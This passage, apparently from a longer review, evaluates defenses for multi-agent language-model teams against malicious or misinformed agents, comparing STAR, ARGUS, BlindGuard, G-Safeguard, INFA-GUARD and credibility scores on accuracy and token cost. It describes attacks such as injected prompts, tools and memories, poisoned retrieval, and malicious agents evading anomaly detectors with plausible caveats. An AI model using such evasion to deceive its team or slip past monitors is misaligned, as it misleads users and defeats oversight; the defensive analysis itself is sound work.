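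The tests used 400 questions from each of three sets: MMLU, CommonsenseQA and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. The backbone models were Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Averaging over the nine combinations of model and question set gives these shares of questions on which the final vote was right:

| Defense | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
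| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |

STAR gained 36.8 points on average over the undefended teams, more than twice as much as ARGUS, and did nearly as well against cooperating attackers as against independent ones. Its results also held up in teams of seven with three malicious agents and four rounds of discussion. On LogiQA with GPT-5-Nano, however, teams using G-Safeguard answered 52.0% of questions correctly under the cooperative attack, compared with 41.0% for teams using STAR. Luo and colleagues report no success rate for the same teams without an attack, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the loss any of these defenses recovered.

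Most of STAR's gain came from the corrections. When Luo and colleagues kept the corrections but let suspicious agents vote, the average gain was still 30.8 points. When they excluded suspicious agents from the vote but left their messages uncorrected, the gain was 12.0 points. This is to be expected when two of five agents are attackers, because they need to persuade only one honest agent to win the vote. Excluding their votes does not help if they have already convinced two of the three honest agents.

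But part of the gain may come from the verifier answering the question itself rather than detecting lies. The verifier sees the question and more or less has to answer it to decide whether an agent's reasoning is sound. In an example from CommonsenseQA, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at the stadium. The right answer is "concert", and the attacker argues for "building". The verifier accepts two sentences about the building's power supply but rejects the conclusion that the building's reliance on electricity is the fundamental reason, with a confidence of only 0.40. Its correction is that the band needs power for its instruments, amplifiers, lighting and sound. The rejected sentence contains no false fact that one could look up. The verifier disagreed about which answer was best, and its correction points the whole team toward the right one.

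STAR adds a verifier that answers every question, isn't controlled by an attacker and can edit the other agents' messages. A fair test would compare the defended team with the verifier answering alone. Luo and colleagues don't report that comparison or name the model that runs the verifier. This matters most for the weakest teams. On CommonsenseQA, STAR raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo teams from 17.5% to 73.0% against independent attackers. If the verifier is a stronger model, much of that rise could come from its own answers rather than from the team recovering its judgment.

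The detection results are also inconclusive. STAR flagged more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but it was allowed to flag up to three agents per round. Flagging three of the five agents at random would catch 60% of the malicious ones on average. Luo and colleagues don't report how many honest agents STAR flagged.

### One sentence of warning

The defense that needs the fewest resources leaves the checking to the agents. Becker and colleagues tested it in their study of honest but misinformed teams, using 1,142 questions on commonsense reasoning, moral judgment and factual knowledge. They had Llama-3.3-70B write a plain false fact for each question and rewrite it in eight styles, such as rumor, hoax and propaganda, giving 10,278 passages. The agents ran on one of three open-weight models: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

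The loss of 12 to 43 points for an agent working alone hardly depended on the style of the passage. No style changed the odds of a wrong answer by more than about a third compared with the plain false fact. For the team experiments, Becker and colleagues kept only passages that two language models had judged to support a wrong answer. On the moral questions, these passages lowered an agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 for all passages together. The gains from the warning therefore apply to misinformation selected for its strength.

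The warning tells every agent that "any extra information provided to participants may be unreliable or incorrect" and instructs them to check such information against their own knowledge and the task before relying on it. The warning appears in the prompts for the discussion, the final answer and the vote.

The warning helped most when all three agents in a team had read the false passage. Accuracy then rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, all except Llama-3.3 on the factual questions. The gains reached 18 points when the team voted and 28 when the last speaker's answer decided. When only one of the three agents had read the false passage, the warning added 6 to 10 points on the commonsense questions and, for GPT-OSS, on the moral ones. In the other cases, the two agents that hadn't read it usually determined the team's answer even without a warning, so there was less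 accuracy to win back. When the passages were true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy, at least under voting.

These are large gains for one sentence, but much of the accuracy loss remains. Misinforming all three agents lowered the debates' accuracy by 14 to 47 points. Even if the hardest-hit team had received the largest gain, its accuracy would still have been about 19 points lower than without the false passage.

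The wording probably matters. Self-Check, the simple baseline in the ARGUS experiments, also adds an instruction to each agent's prompt, but it raised task success by only 1.4 points on average. It tells agents to reconsider whether their intended actions could be harmful, whereas Becker and colleagues' sentence is about whether the information is true. A false claim about a software library or a planet looks harmless, so an agent can follow Self-Check's instruction and still believe the claim. Becker and colleagues also had no malicious agent that kept arguing for the false claim, so a warning about "extra information" might not make agents more skeptical of a teammate who did so for five rounds.

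The timing of a fact-check also matters. Becker and colleagues also tried a verifier agent that read the debate before the final vote, listed the claims that the question itself didn't support, and said how plausible each one was. Its report changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and on the moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for two of the models. The agents had already stated their solutions when they received the report. ARGUS and STAR intervene earlier, before the recipient reads the message, and they replace the false claim instead of only casting doubt on it.

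### Claims the model cannot judge

ARGUS uses a language model to screen other agents' messages, and the warning is an instruction to each agent to screen messages itself. Both defenses rely on what a language model learned in training. Often this is the same model that runs the agents, in which case the checker has the same gaps in its knowledge as they do.

Suppose an attacker plants 100 false claims and the backbone model can recognize 80 of them when asked directly. If the agents already reject those 80, only the other 20 do harm. A checker running on the same model would pass all 20, because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the agents. The checker would catch 80% of false claims when tested alone but add nothing to the team's accuracy. A source that also recognized 80% of false claims, but whose gaps were unrelated to the model's, would catch about 16 of the 20.

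Real agents do not use their knowledge this consistently. They often accept claims they could have recognized as false, especially when a persuasive argument comes with them. These are the errors that ARGUS and the warning can prevent, because they make the model check claims against its existing knowledge. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, rereading a message sentence by sentence doesn't supply it. The model may even "correct" a true statement about a recent event because its training data ended too early. Luo and colleagues name outside knowledge as a next step for STAR.

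*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested how much outside knowledge helps 19 models, each working as a single research agent. In each of 60 invented scenarios, a search had returned a false document, and the agent decided whether to include it in a summary for its user. With no protection, the agents passed on about 88% of the documents on average. One sentence refuting the document lowered this to 39%, a critical note on its source lowered it to 15%, and the two together lowered it to about 5%.

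The unprotected agents passed on nearly all of the false documents about charities and worthless products, but only about three quarters of those about health. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten false health documents and accepted all ten about charities. One plausible reason is that a model's training data covers a good deal of medicine but can't show whether a newly named charity is real. A checker running on Claude Sonnet 4 would presumably miss the false charity documents too.

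The drop from 88% to 39% is much larger than anything ARGUS gained from receiving the truth. The two results are compatible, because the false claims in the ARGUS tasks contradicted knowledge that the models had, and many of Schlichtkrull's did not. But they are a poor basis for comparing retrieval with internal knowledge. Schlichtkrull compared a refutation with no check at all, so a general warning might have had part of the same effect. Every document in the test was false, so an agent that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Several Llama models passed on nothing once they had the note on the source, and the test can't show whether they would have accepted a true document with a similar note.

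Schlichtkrull also wrote the refutations himself. A deployed checker has to find its own, and he puts the best current fact-checking systems at 60 to 65% accuracy on real claims. Suppose a checker finds the right refutation for 62.5% of the documents and doesn't help the agents with the rest. The agents would then pass on about 57% of the false documents, and the improvement would shrink from 49 points to around 30. It would shrink further if the checker wrongly confirmed some of the documents.

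*Tool-MAD* (2026) tests debating agents that use web search and document retrieval, and can fetch new evidence as the argument develops. The system did better than other forms of debate on four sets of fact-checking questions. This supports the idea that retrieval helps a team judge claims put to it, but doesn't show that retrieval helps a team recover after one of its members has absorbed a false claim. A direct comparison would run the same attacked team twice, once with a checker that retrieves evidence and once with a checker that relies on its training, and would include both claims the model has knowledge about and claims it doesn't. None of the experiments on ARGUS, STAR or the warning made this comparison.

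Retrieval also gives attackers a new target. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, points out that fact-checking agents depend on search engines, databases and browsers that others can manipulate. It describes an attack called Fact2Fiction, which plants false evidence tailored to the way a fact-checking system breaks a claim into parts. A simpler version of the problem could arise in the ARGUS experiments if the checker searched the same poisoned database that the agents share. It could then retrieve the attacker's document and cite it as confirmation.

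## How much do reputation scores and detectors of compromised agents win back?

Reputation scores and detectors assess agents instead of individual claims. In principle, they could stop a lie that no language model would recognize, if the liar's record or behavior is suspicious. But most of them need data on which agents were wrong. The credibility scores of Ebrahimi and colleagues depend on a judge that grades every answer while the system runs, and most detectors depend on labeled conversations collected in advance. The quality of those grades and labels limits how much accuracy these defenses can recover.

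### Updating a credibility score

After each question, the program updates every agent's score by this rule:

New score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × grade)

The judge supplies each agent's contribution and the team's grade. Suppose agents A, B and E all start with a score of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The team gets the first question wrong (grade −1), and the judge puts the contributions at 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for E. The team gets the second question right (grade 1), with contributions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

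| Agent | After the wrong answer | After the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 × 0.98 = 0.490 | 0.490 × 1.04 = 0.510 |
| B | 0.500 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.495 × 1.05 = 0.520 |
| E | 0.500 × 0.93 = 0.465 | 0.465 × 1.01 = 0.470 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues' worked examples do not quite follow this rule. In one example, the team answered wrongly and the score of an agent with zero contribution rose from 0.4841 to 0.4940, although the formula would have left it unchanged. All ten updates in their two examples fit if the program first subtracts an equal share (one fifth in a team of five) from each contribution and uses a learning rate of about 0.1. An agent that contributes less than its share then gains score when the team is wrong and loses score when the team is right. For the two questions in the table, this version gives the same final scores as the formula to three decimal places, so the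 discrepancy probably has little effect on the agents' ranking.

The scores change slowly. No score in the published examples changes by much more than 2% on one question, and at that rate an agent's score would take about 45 straight losses to fall from 0.5 to 0.2. In a weighted vote, two honest agents can outvote three adversaries only once each adversary's score is below two thirds of an honest agent's. If the ratio shifts by 2% per question, that takes about 20 questions. A single honest agent facing four adversaries would need about 70 questions.

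The experiments used the scores in two ways, both more complex than a weighted vote. In most experiments, a coordinator (another language model) received all the answers and their scores and wrote the final answer, but it could disregard the scores. In the rest, the agents did not communicate, and a program turned their answers into vectors, averaged the vectors using the scores as weights, and returned the answer closest to the average.

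### Results when most agents are adversaries

The main experiments had two honest agents and three told to insert subtle errors. All five ran on the same small model (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B), and GPT-4o mini was the judge. On three sets of mathematics and statistics questions, giving the coordinator the scores raised accuracy by 5.5 to 25.5 points. For example, Qwen2.5 teams with randomly chosen links went from 65% to 75.5% on GSM8K, the set of grade-school arithmetic problems. On open-ended research questions, the effect ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51. Those questions have no answer key, so the figures apparently depend on the same judge whose grades set the scores.

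However, a coordinator without scores is a weak baseline. A plain majority vote, which needs no judge, beat the scored coordinator on GSM8K even though three of the five agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that the judge had trouble working out which agent had contributed what to a long calculation. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, the scored coordinator came first and the majority vote second.

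The experiments without communication isolate the effect of the weights best, because only the weights differ between the two conditions. Compared with equal weights, credibility scores raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 teams from 54.0% to 57.6% on GSM8K, from 27.0% to 32.75% on the harder MATH problems, and from 35% to 37% on the multiple-choice questions. These gains are much smaller than the largest ones for the coordinator. On GSM8K, preventing communication helped more than scoring the agents did. Agents that did not communicate and had equal weights reached 54.0%, while communicating agents with credibility scores reached 47.5% with random links and 43.0% in a chain. On MATH, the communicating teams did as well or better, with 40.0% for random links and 32.0% for the chain.

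Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries from one to four. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed within two points of 31%, while the alternatives never exceeded 24%. They present this as stability, but the questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. A team that scores only 31% with four honest agents has little accuracy to lose to an attacker.

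The scored coordinator also did best in a separate test on a chain of one honest agent and four adversaries. However, its chain was sorted by credibility and the other methods' chains were not, so the order in which the agents spoke may explain some of its advantage. None of these experiments gives the accuracy of a team without adversaries, so we cannot calculate what share of the lost accuracy the defenses recovered.

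### Where would the grades come from?

This scheme depends on its judge. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge of the Qwen2.5 teams, accuracy on GSM8K fell by "54%" from 75.5%. That would leave about 35% if the drop is relative, or about 22% if it is in percentage points. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contributions for a team of five.

Even with a better judge, GPT-4o mini, the scored coordinator did poorly on programming. The judge often passed code that didn't work, although it received a reference solution and a set of test functions for each task. On a sample of 50 tasks, the coordinator solved 16% with agents linked in a chain and 12% with random links, while a single Llama 3.2 agent solved 32% before it exchanged any messages.

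A judge can also recognize a wrong answer but blame the wrong agent for it. In one published example, the right answer was B and the team answered C. The agent that had argued for C at every step kept its score of 0.5139. Another agent, which started with B and held to it through the first three exchanges, lost 2%.

A deployed system would rarely have a reference solution, because an operator who had one would have little need for the agents. Some tasks produce usable feedback of their own, such as whether a program passes its tests or a set of accounts balances. For a research summary or a plan, the feedback may come months later or never. The operator would then have to rely on the opinion of a language model, which, like a fact-checker, can face claims it can't judge. The problem may be worse here, because a judge that accepts one lie also gives the liar's next one more weight.

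A much stronger judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the judge the task directly might then be more effective.

### Learning to rank messages in advance

Feng and Pan's defense, SentinelNet, needs the answer key only during training. They simulated debates under three kinds of attack, using questions from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and labeled the records by whether the answer was correct. Each training example contains the question, a summary of the discussion so far, a good reply, a bad reply and a reference answer. The detector learns to score the good reply higher than the bad one. After deployment, each agent has a copy of the detector and uses its scores to decide which neighbors to drop.

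The labels mark answers as right or wrong, so the detector presumably learns to recognize wrong answers more than malicious intent. An honest agent that has made a mistake should therefore also rank low. This helps accuracy, but it makes "detection of malicious agents" a slightly misleading description.

Feng and Pan report that SentinelNet identified nearly all malicious agents within two rounds on six sets of questions, and that it recovers about 80% of system accuracy after the first elimination and about 95% after the second. These percentages could be shares of the original accuracy or of the accuracy lost to the attack. With the invented accuracies from the first section (85% without an attack and 60% with one), 95% of the original accuracy is about 81%, which is a recovered share of 83%. The two readings differ much more for the first elimination, because 80% of the original accuracy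 is 68%, which is a recovered share of only 32% rather than 80%.

Another way to rank messages is by attention, the weights that the language model reading them gives to different parts of its input. *Attention Knows Whom to Trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) bases trust between agents on these weights. An operator needs access to the attention weights to use this method, and providers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't normally offer it. Feng and Pan count the method among defenses that improve resilience but often need central control, extra computation or trust criteria fixed in advance.

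### A detector trained on labeled attacks

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard's graph neural network on records of conversations between teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. They had assigned the attackers themselves, so they knew which agents those were. If p is the network's estimate of the probability that an agent is under attack, training minimizes −log p for agents under attack and −log(1 − p) for honest ones, which penalizes confident mistakes the most.

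They then tested the trained detector on teams running five different backbone models in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. Averaged over these 20 combinations, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Before agents exchange messages | After three rounds, no defense | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CommonsenseQA | 26.5% | 51.3% | 29.9% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 15.6% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
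| Prompt, GSM8K | 9.9% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Tool | 16.6% | 37.7% | 25.0% |
| Memory | 9.9% | 31.9% | 16.9% |

Under prompt attacks, G-Safeguard prevented 86% of the spread on CommonsenseQA and all of it on MMLU. It prevented 60% of the spread under tool attacks and 68% under memory attacks. It generally cannot repair errors that exist before the first exchange, because cutting the flagged agents' outgoing channels only stops errors from spreading.

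This explains much of the unevenness under tool attacks. Wang and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o-mini, working alone, had resisted the malicious instruction. As a result, only about 3% of GPT-4o-mini agents were misbehaving at the start, and nearly all the later damage came through the channels. G-Safeguard reduced their ASR from 37.6% to 3.5%. The cases were not selected this way for Llama-3.1-70B, and about 46% of its agents were misbehaving before they had read any messages. G-Safeguard reduced their final ASR only from 69.0% to 55.4%.

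With Claude 3.5 Haiku, G-Safeguard raised the average ASR of tool attacks from 20.2% to 26.9%, with increases in all four topologies. The detector had learned from GPT-4o-mini's conversations and may have cut off honest agents that had been steering the others away from the malicious tool. It carried over better to larger teams than to a different model. After training on teams of eight, it worked on teams of 20 to 80 without retraining, and in a team of 65 it lowered ASR from 50.8% to 11.5%.

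The paper's abstract says that G-Safeguard recovers "over 40% of the performance" under prompt attacks. This seems to refer to the largest drops in attack success rate (ASR), such as 45 points for DeepSeek-V3 in a star network, and it isn't a recovered share of accuracy. The introduction gives an average ASR reduction of 16.27 points for memory attacks, but the results table lists a drop of 33.58 points for a test in which ASR fell from 18.13% to 9.95%, a drop of only 8.18 points. Correcting this error lowers the average to 15.0 points.

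### Looking for the unusual agent

Real attackers don't come with labels, so *BlindGuard* proposes a detector that trains only on normal conversations. It represents each agent by three vectors, one for its own reply, one for the average reply of its neighbors and one for the average of the whole team. To give the detector something to find, the training program picks agents at random and distorts their reply vectors:

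Distorted vector = reply vector + 0.8 × length of the reply vector × a random direction

A small neural network, the encoder, learns to produce similar outputs for normal agents and different ones for distorted agents. In use, it gives each agent a score:

Anomaly score = −(average cosine similarity between the agent's output and those of all agents in the team)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as their directions diverge. Every test team has three attackers, and the program flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their channels.

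The score measures how unusual an agent is, and an unusual agent may be right or wrong. In the ring from the first section, suppose the similarity is 0.9 between two agents that give the same answer, 0.5 between two that disagree, and 1 between an agent and itself. In round 1, A, B and C answer Jupiter and score −0.76, while D and E answer Saturn and score −0.68. The higher score makes D and E look the most suspicious, as they should. By round 2, A has switched to Saturn, so the three Saturn agents score −0.76, and B and C, the only ones with the right answer, look the most suspicious. This kind of detector has to act before most agents accept the false claim.

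*BlindGuard* describes two failures of the score on a question about how likely a pupil was to have to hand in his homework. Some malicious agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework too. Some honest agents raised suspicion because they set out the calculation in an unusual format or added an assumption.

Even so, BlindGuard considerably reduced the spread of attacks. In six tests of prompt, tool and memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents, each run in four topologies, the attack success rate after three rounds averaged 30.5% without a defense, 14.3% with BlindGuard and 9.8% with G-Safeguard, which was trained on labeled attacks. The differences were larger with Qwen3-8B, a weaker model that the attacks misled more often. In random graphs under prompt attacks on CommonsenseQA, 75.3% of Qwen3-8B agents ended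 with wrong answers without a defense, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard.

### How much comes from cutting channels?

Flagging three agents and silencing them reduces the amount of communication, whoever they are. Some of the drop in ASR might therefore have nothing to do with finding the attackers. *BlindGuard* contains enough results to estimate how much, at least for GPT-4o-mini agents on CommonsenseQA. In one experiment, the program skipped the trained encoder and calculated the anomaly score directly from ordinary sentence embeddings, the vectors that an off-the-shelf model produces from the replies. Two older general-purpose methods for finding unusual nodes in a graph, DOMINANT and TAM, also served as baselines. The figures for prompt attacks, averaged over the four topologies, are:

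| Method | AUC | ASR@3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 41.9% |
| DOMINANT | 0.44 | 33.3% |
| TAM | 0.53 | 29.3% |
| Plain sentence embeddings | 0.70 | 28.3% |
| BlindGuard | 0.79 | 24.9% |
| G-Safeguard | above 0.99 | 19.1% |

Plain embeddings achieve 80% of BlindGuard's reduction in ASR, and the trained encoder accounts for the remaining 3.3 points. The results are similar under memory attacks, where ASR is 24.8% without a defense, 10.9% with plain embeddings and 8.2% with BlindGuard. Plain embeddings did worse on average, but the paper's description of them as "consistently inferior" is too strong, because under prompt attacks they had a better AUC than BlindGuard in random graphs and a lower ASR in stars.

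TAM has an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing, yet it achieves about three quarters of BlindGuard's reduction. DOMINANT ranks the agents worse than chance and still achieves half. Much of the benefit under prompt attacks therefore seems to come from having fewer open channels. Cutting off three agents at random would be an obvious control, but *BlindGuard* doesn't include it.

Correctly identifying the compromised agents mattered more under memory attacks. TAM (AUC 0.55) reduced ASR only about 40% as much as BlindGuard did, and DOMINANT (AUC 0.38) left ASR slightly higher than it was without a defense.

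Multiple-choice questions are also an easy test for this remedy, because an agent that receives no messages can still answer on its own. But in the ARGUS tasks, a team can lose a silenced agent's share of the work.

### Replacing attackers and repairing replies

INFA-GUARD tries to avoid that loss by keeping every position in the team filled. To recognize infected agents, it also has to track how each agent's replies change. Zhou and colleagues therefore give its detector three vectors for each agent, representing its latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average of its replies so far. The detector learns from labeled examples to estimate both p(malicious) and p(infected).

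An infected agent must have picked up the false claim from a neighbor. To build this into the detector, Zhou and colleagues add a penalty during training:

Penalty = p(infected) × (1 − highest p(malicious) among neighbors)² × (1 − highest p(infected) among neighbors)²

Suppose the detector gives A a 0.8 probability of being infected. If it gives A's neighbor E a 0.9 probability of being malicious, and gives no neighbor more than a 0.2 probability of being infected, the penalty is about 0.005. If no neighbor has more than a 0.1 probability of being either, the penalty is 0.52, and training pushes the detector to lower its estimate for A or raise one for a neighbor. A similar rule applies after deployment. When the program finds an apparently infected agent with no flagged neighbor, it either clears the agent or flags the most suspicious neighbor, so detecting A's changed answer can lead it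 to flag E.

After the program has replaced the malicious agents, GPT-4o rewrites the infected agents' replies. Its instructions go beyond removing false content and include the sentence "Give the correct answer, taking into account the other agents' responses". When the agents run on GPT-4o-mini, part of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's own answers, as with STAR's verifier. For fairness, Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o in the competing defenses that need a language model, but G-Safeguard doesn't need one, so it didn't get this help.

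INFA-GUARD's advantage over G-Safeguard is moderate when measured by majority vote. Averaged across the prompt and memory attacks on both backbone models, the majority vote was right on 55.6% of questions without a defense, 83.5% with G-Safeguard and 88.6% with INFA-GUARD, so G-Safeguard achieved 85% of INFA-GUARD's gain. Most of the percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test had 60 questions. If so, the average difference of five points is about three questions per test. INFA-GUARD was ahead in six of the eight tests and tied in the other two (both on GSM8K), which is fairly convincing evidence that it does better, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

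Zhou and colleagues also removed the parts of INFA-GUARD one at a time. Removing the remedy, apparently in favor of simply cutting channels, did the most harm. ASR rose to 12.9% and the share of correct votes fell to 86.5%. Their discussion doesn't name the test behind these figures, so the size of the effect depends on which of the full system's results one compares them with:

| GPT-4o-mini agents | No defense | Without the remedy | Full INFA-GUARD |
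|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@3, if the test was the memory attack | 38.3% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| ASR@3, if it was the average of all five tests | 44.8% | 12.9% | 10.6% |

On the first reading, detection and cutting channels account for 79% of the total reduction in ASR, and on the second, 93%. Replacement and rewriting account for the rest, 2 to 7 points. They also raise the share of correct votes by 3.5 to 10 points. The ablation treats the two as one component, so it can't show whether the gain comes from keeping the team complete or from GPT-4o's answers. Running INFA-GUARD with replacement but no rewriting would separate their effects, and having GPT-4o-mini do the rewriting would show how much the stronger model contributes.

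## What do the defenses cost in tokens, money and time?

A defense that recovers ten points of accuracy may still not be worth using if it triples the cost of every task. Zhou and colleagues report token counts for INFA-GUARD and six other defenses, and *BlindGuard* reports a running time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARGUS adds computation, but the June 2025 version of their paper gives no figures for tokens, money or time. Readers have to estimate these figures for a checker like ARGUS from its design.

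### Counting all the tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Prompt tokens are the text a model reads, completion tokens are the text it writes, and providers usually charge several times as much for the latter. A defense uses tokens for its own calls, but it also changes how much the agents themselves read and write. The full overhead includes both effects:

Total token overhead = (defense tokens + defended backbone tokens − undefended backbone tokens) ÷ undefended backbone tokens

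Suppose a team of agents uses 1,000 tokens on a task without a defense. If a detector uses 100 tokens but cuts so many communication channels that the agents use only 500, the total falls to 600, an overhead of −40%. If a rewriter also uses 100 tokens but its corrections lengthen the messages until the agents use 1,200, the total rises to 1,300, an overhead of 30%. A paper that counts only the defense's own tokens would report an overhead of 10% in both cases.

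The reported overhead also depends on the denominator. If the paper divides the detector's 100 tokens by the 500 that the defended agents use, the overhead appears to be 20%, even though the detector saves the operator money.

### Token counts for seven defenses

Zhou and colleagues divide the tokens used by each defense's own model by the tokens used by the backbone model. They do not say whether the backbone tokens come from the defended or the undefended team, or which attack they counted tokens under. The last column below gives their results for memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents. Under these attacks, the majority vote without a defense was right on 63.3% of questions.

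| Defense | Own prompt tokens, share of backbone's | Own completion tokens, share of backbone's | Correct votes under memory attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| INFA-GUARD | 7.2% | 9.3% | 96.7% |
| AgentSafe | 36.2% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| Challenger | 52.1% | 7.9% | 71.7% |
| AgentXposed (two versions) | 65.0–65.5% | 205.7–206.6% | 75.0% |
| Inspector | 227.1% | 74.9% | 78.7% |

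Using more tokens did not give more protection. Inspector read more than twice as much text as the agents, yet its teams did about as well as those with AgentSafe, which used a sixth as many prompt tokens. AgentXposed wrote twice as much text as the agents, probably because it questions them to uncover hidden intentions. INFA-GUARD uses few tokens because it calls a language model only to rewrite the replies of agents it considers infected. It should therefore use even fewer when there is no attack, though it would still rewrite the replies of agents it wrongly flags. ARGUS, by contrast, checks messages even when no agent is lying.

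The zeros for G-Safeguard mean only that it makes no language-model calls. It still changes what the agents read by cutting channels between them. In the memory-attack test, the agents used 35% fewer prompt tokens and 13% fewer completion tokens with INFA-GUARD than with G-Safeguard. This is surprising because INFA-GUARD keeps the channels open, and cutting them should shorten the agents' prompts. The rewritten replies may have been much shorter than the originals, or copying a trustworthy agent's reply may have saved some calls. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference.

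If the shares in the table refer to the defended backbone and also hold for memory attacks, then for every 100 prompt tokens used by a team with G-Safeguard, a team with INFA-GUARD uses about 70, of which 65 are for the agents and about 5 for the defense. For every 100 completion tokens, it uses about 95. INFA-GUARD thus uses fewer tokens than G-Safeguard even when its own calls are counted. The published percentages compare only the two defended teams, so we cannot use them to calculate the total overhead relative to a team with no defense.

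### Fewer tokens can cost more money

These defenses make their own calls to GPT-4o instead of the agents' backbone model, so their share of tokens differs from their share of cost. If a GPT-4o token cost ten times as much as a GPT-4o-mini token (an invented ratio), INFA-GUARD's own calls would add 72% to the agents' prompt costs and 93% to their completion costs. Inspector's prompts alone would cost almost 23 times as much as the agents' prompts.

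At the same price ratio, INFA-GUARD would cost more than G-Safeguard, by 12% for prompts and 68% for completions, even though it uses fewer tokens of both kinds. The break-even ratio is about 7.5 for prompt tokens and 1.6 for completion tokens, so the ratio for the whole bill lies between the two. An operator could save money by running INFA-GUARD on GPT-4o-mini, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how much protection would be lost.

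Prices can also change how defenses compare when every model costs the same. Suppose the agents read four tokens for each one they write, and a completion token costs four times as much as a prompt token. Inspector then adds 197% to the team's tokens and AgentXposed adds 94%. The gap in money is much smaller, at 151% for Inspector and 136% for AgentXposed, because AgentXposed adds many more completion tokens.

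### How many calls does a checker add?

A checker that reads every message on the channels it monitors makes

Extra calls = monitored channels × rounds × messages per channel in each round

Li and colleagues ran teams of three to six agents for five rounds and monitored all channels but one. The table assumes that each agent makes one call per round and sends the resulting message to all its neighbors. It leaves out the planning and concluding agents.

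| Team, five rounds | Channels | Agents' own calls | Checks on all channels but one | One check per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ring of five | 10 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Six agents, all connected | 30 | 30 | 145 | 30 |

In a fully connected team, the number of channels, and therefore of checks, grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Some of these checks may be avoidable, because agents in the ARGUS experiments could address one message to several recipients, and checking each channel separately means checking the same text repeatedly. Checking each message once and sending every recipient the corrected copy would cut the 145 checks to 30.

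Monitoring fewer channels would also save money. Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests that more monitoring generally improved the defense, but they warn that it uses more resources and may lower task success by interfering too much. They consider monitoring all channels but one a reasonable compromise, though this saves only one check in ten in the ring and one in thirty in the fully connected team of six. They don't publish results for fewer channels, so an operator can't tell how well monitoring half of them would work.

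STAR makes one checking call per agent in each round, as in the last column. In Luo and colleagues' main experiments, which used five agents and three rounds, STAR made 15 calls, as many as the agents did. Longer replies make these calls longer but don't increase their number.

The credibility scores of Ebrahimi and colleagues need only two calls to the judge per question. But to estimate the agents' contributions, the judge reads the final answer, all the agents' outputs and the record of their conversation, so its prompt grows with the amount of discussion. Using the Shapley value instead can take much more computation. Five agents can form 31 non-empty teams, and the program has to grade an answer from each. If the agents communicate, their answers depend on who else is in the team, so each team has to hold its own discussion. Agents take part 80 times across the 31 discussions, compared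 with five times for the original team alone. With ten agents, they take part 5,120 times, compared with 10. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value only for agents that don't communicate.

### Token and money costs in the ring

Counting calls underestimates how many tokens a checker uses when it explains itself. ARGUS's corrective agent has to write out its whole analysis before the revised message, so it will usually write considerably more than the agent whose message it checks.

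Suppose the ring of five agents runs for five rounds. In each round, every agent reads 500 tokens of instructions and writes a 200-token message. From round 2, it also reads its two neighbors' messages. A concluding agent then reads 500 tokens of instructions and all 25 messages, and writes a 500-token answer. In total, the undefended team uses 26,000 prompt tokens and 5,500 completion tokens.

Now a checker examines nine of the ten channels in every round. For each message, it reads 1,200 tokens, mostly its own instructions, and writes 640, of which 240 are the revised message. Its 45 calls use 54,000 prompt tokens and 28,800 completion tokens. Because the revised messages are 40 tokens longer than the originals, the agents also read 1,440 additional tokens. (The record for the concluding agent keeps the originals.) With invented prices of $1 per million prompt tokens and $4 per million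 completion tokens, the accounts are:

| Ring of five, invented figures | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 26,000 | 81,440 |
| Completion tokens | 5,500 | 34,300 |
| All tokens | 31,500 | 115,740 |
| Cost per task | $0.048 | $0.219 |

The total token overhead is 267%, but the bill rises by 355% because many of the added tokens are completions, which cost more than prompt tokens. A discount for repeated text would lower the bill, since the checker reads the same instructions 45 times. Using a stronger model for the checker would raise it again.

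We can also divide the extra cost by the extra successes. If every task were attacked and ARGUS added a hypothetical 17 cents per task, its average gain of 7.23 percentage points in task success would work out to about $2.36 per additional success. If attackers target only one task in twenty, the operator still pays for checks on all twenty, so each additional success costs about $47, before counting any accuracy lost on the other nineteen. That could be reasonable for an agent that moves money but far too expensive for one that answers trivia.

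The one-sentence warning that Becker and colleagues tested on honest but misinformed teams adds far fewer tokens. If it is 50 tokens long and appears in all 26 prompts in the ring, it adds 1,300 tokens, or about 4%.

### Training costs

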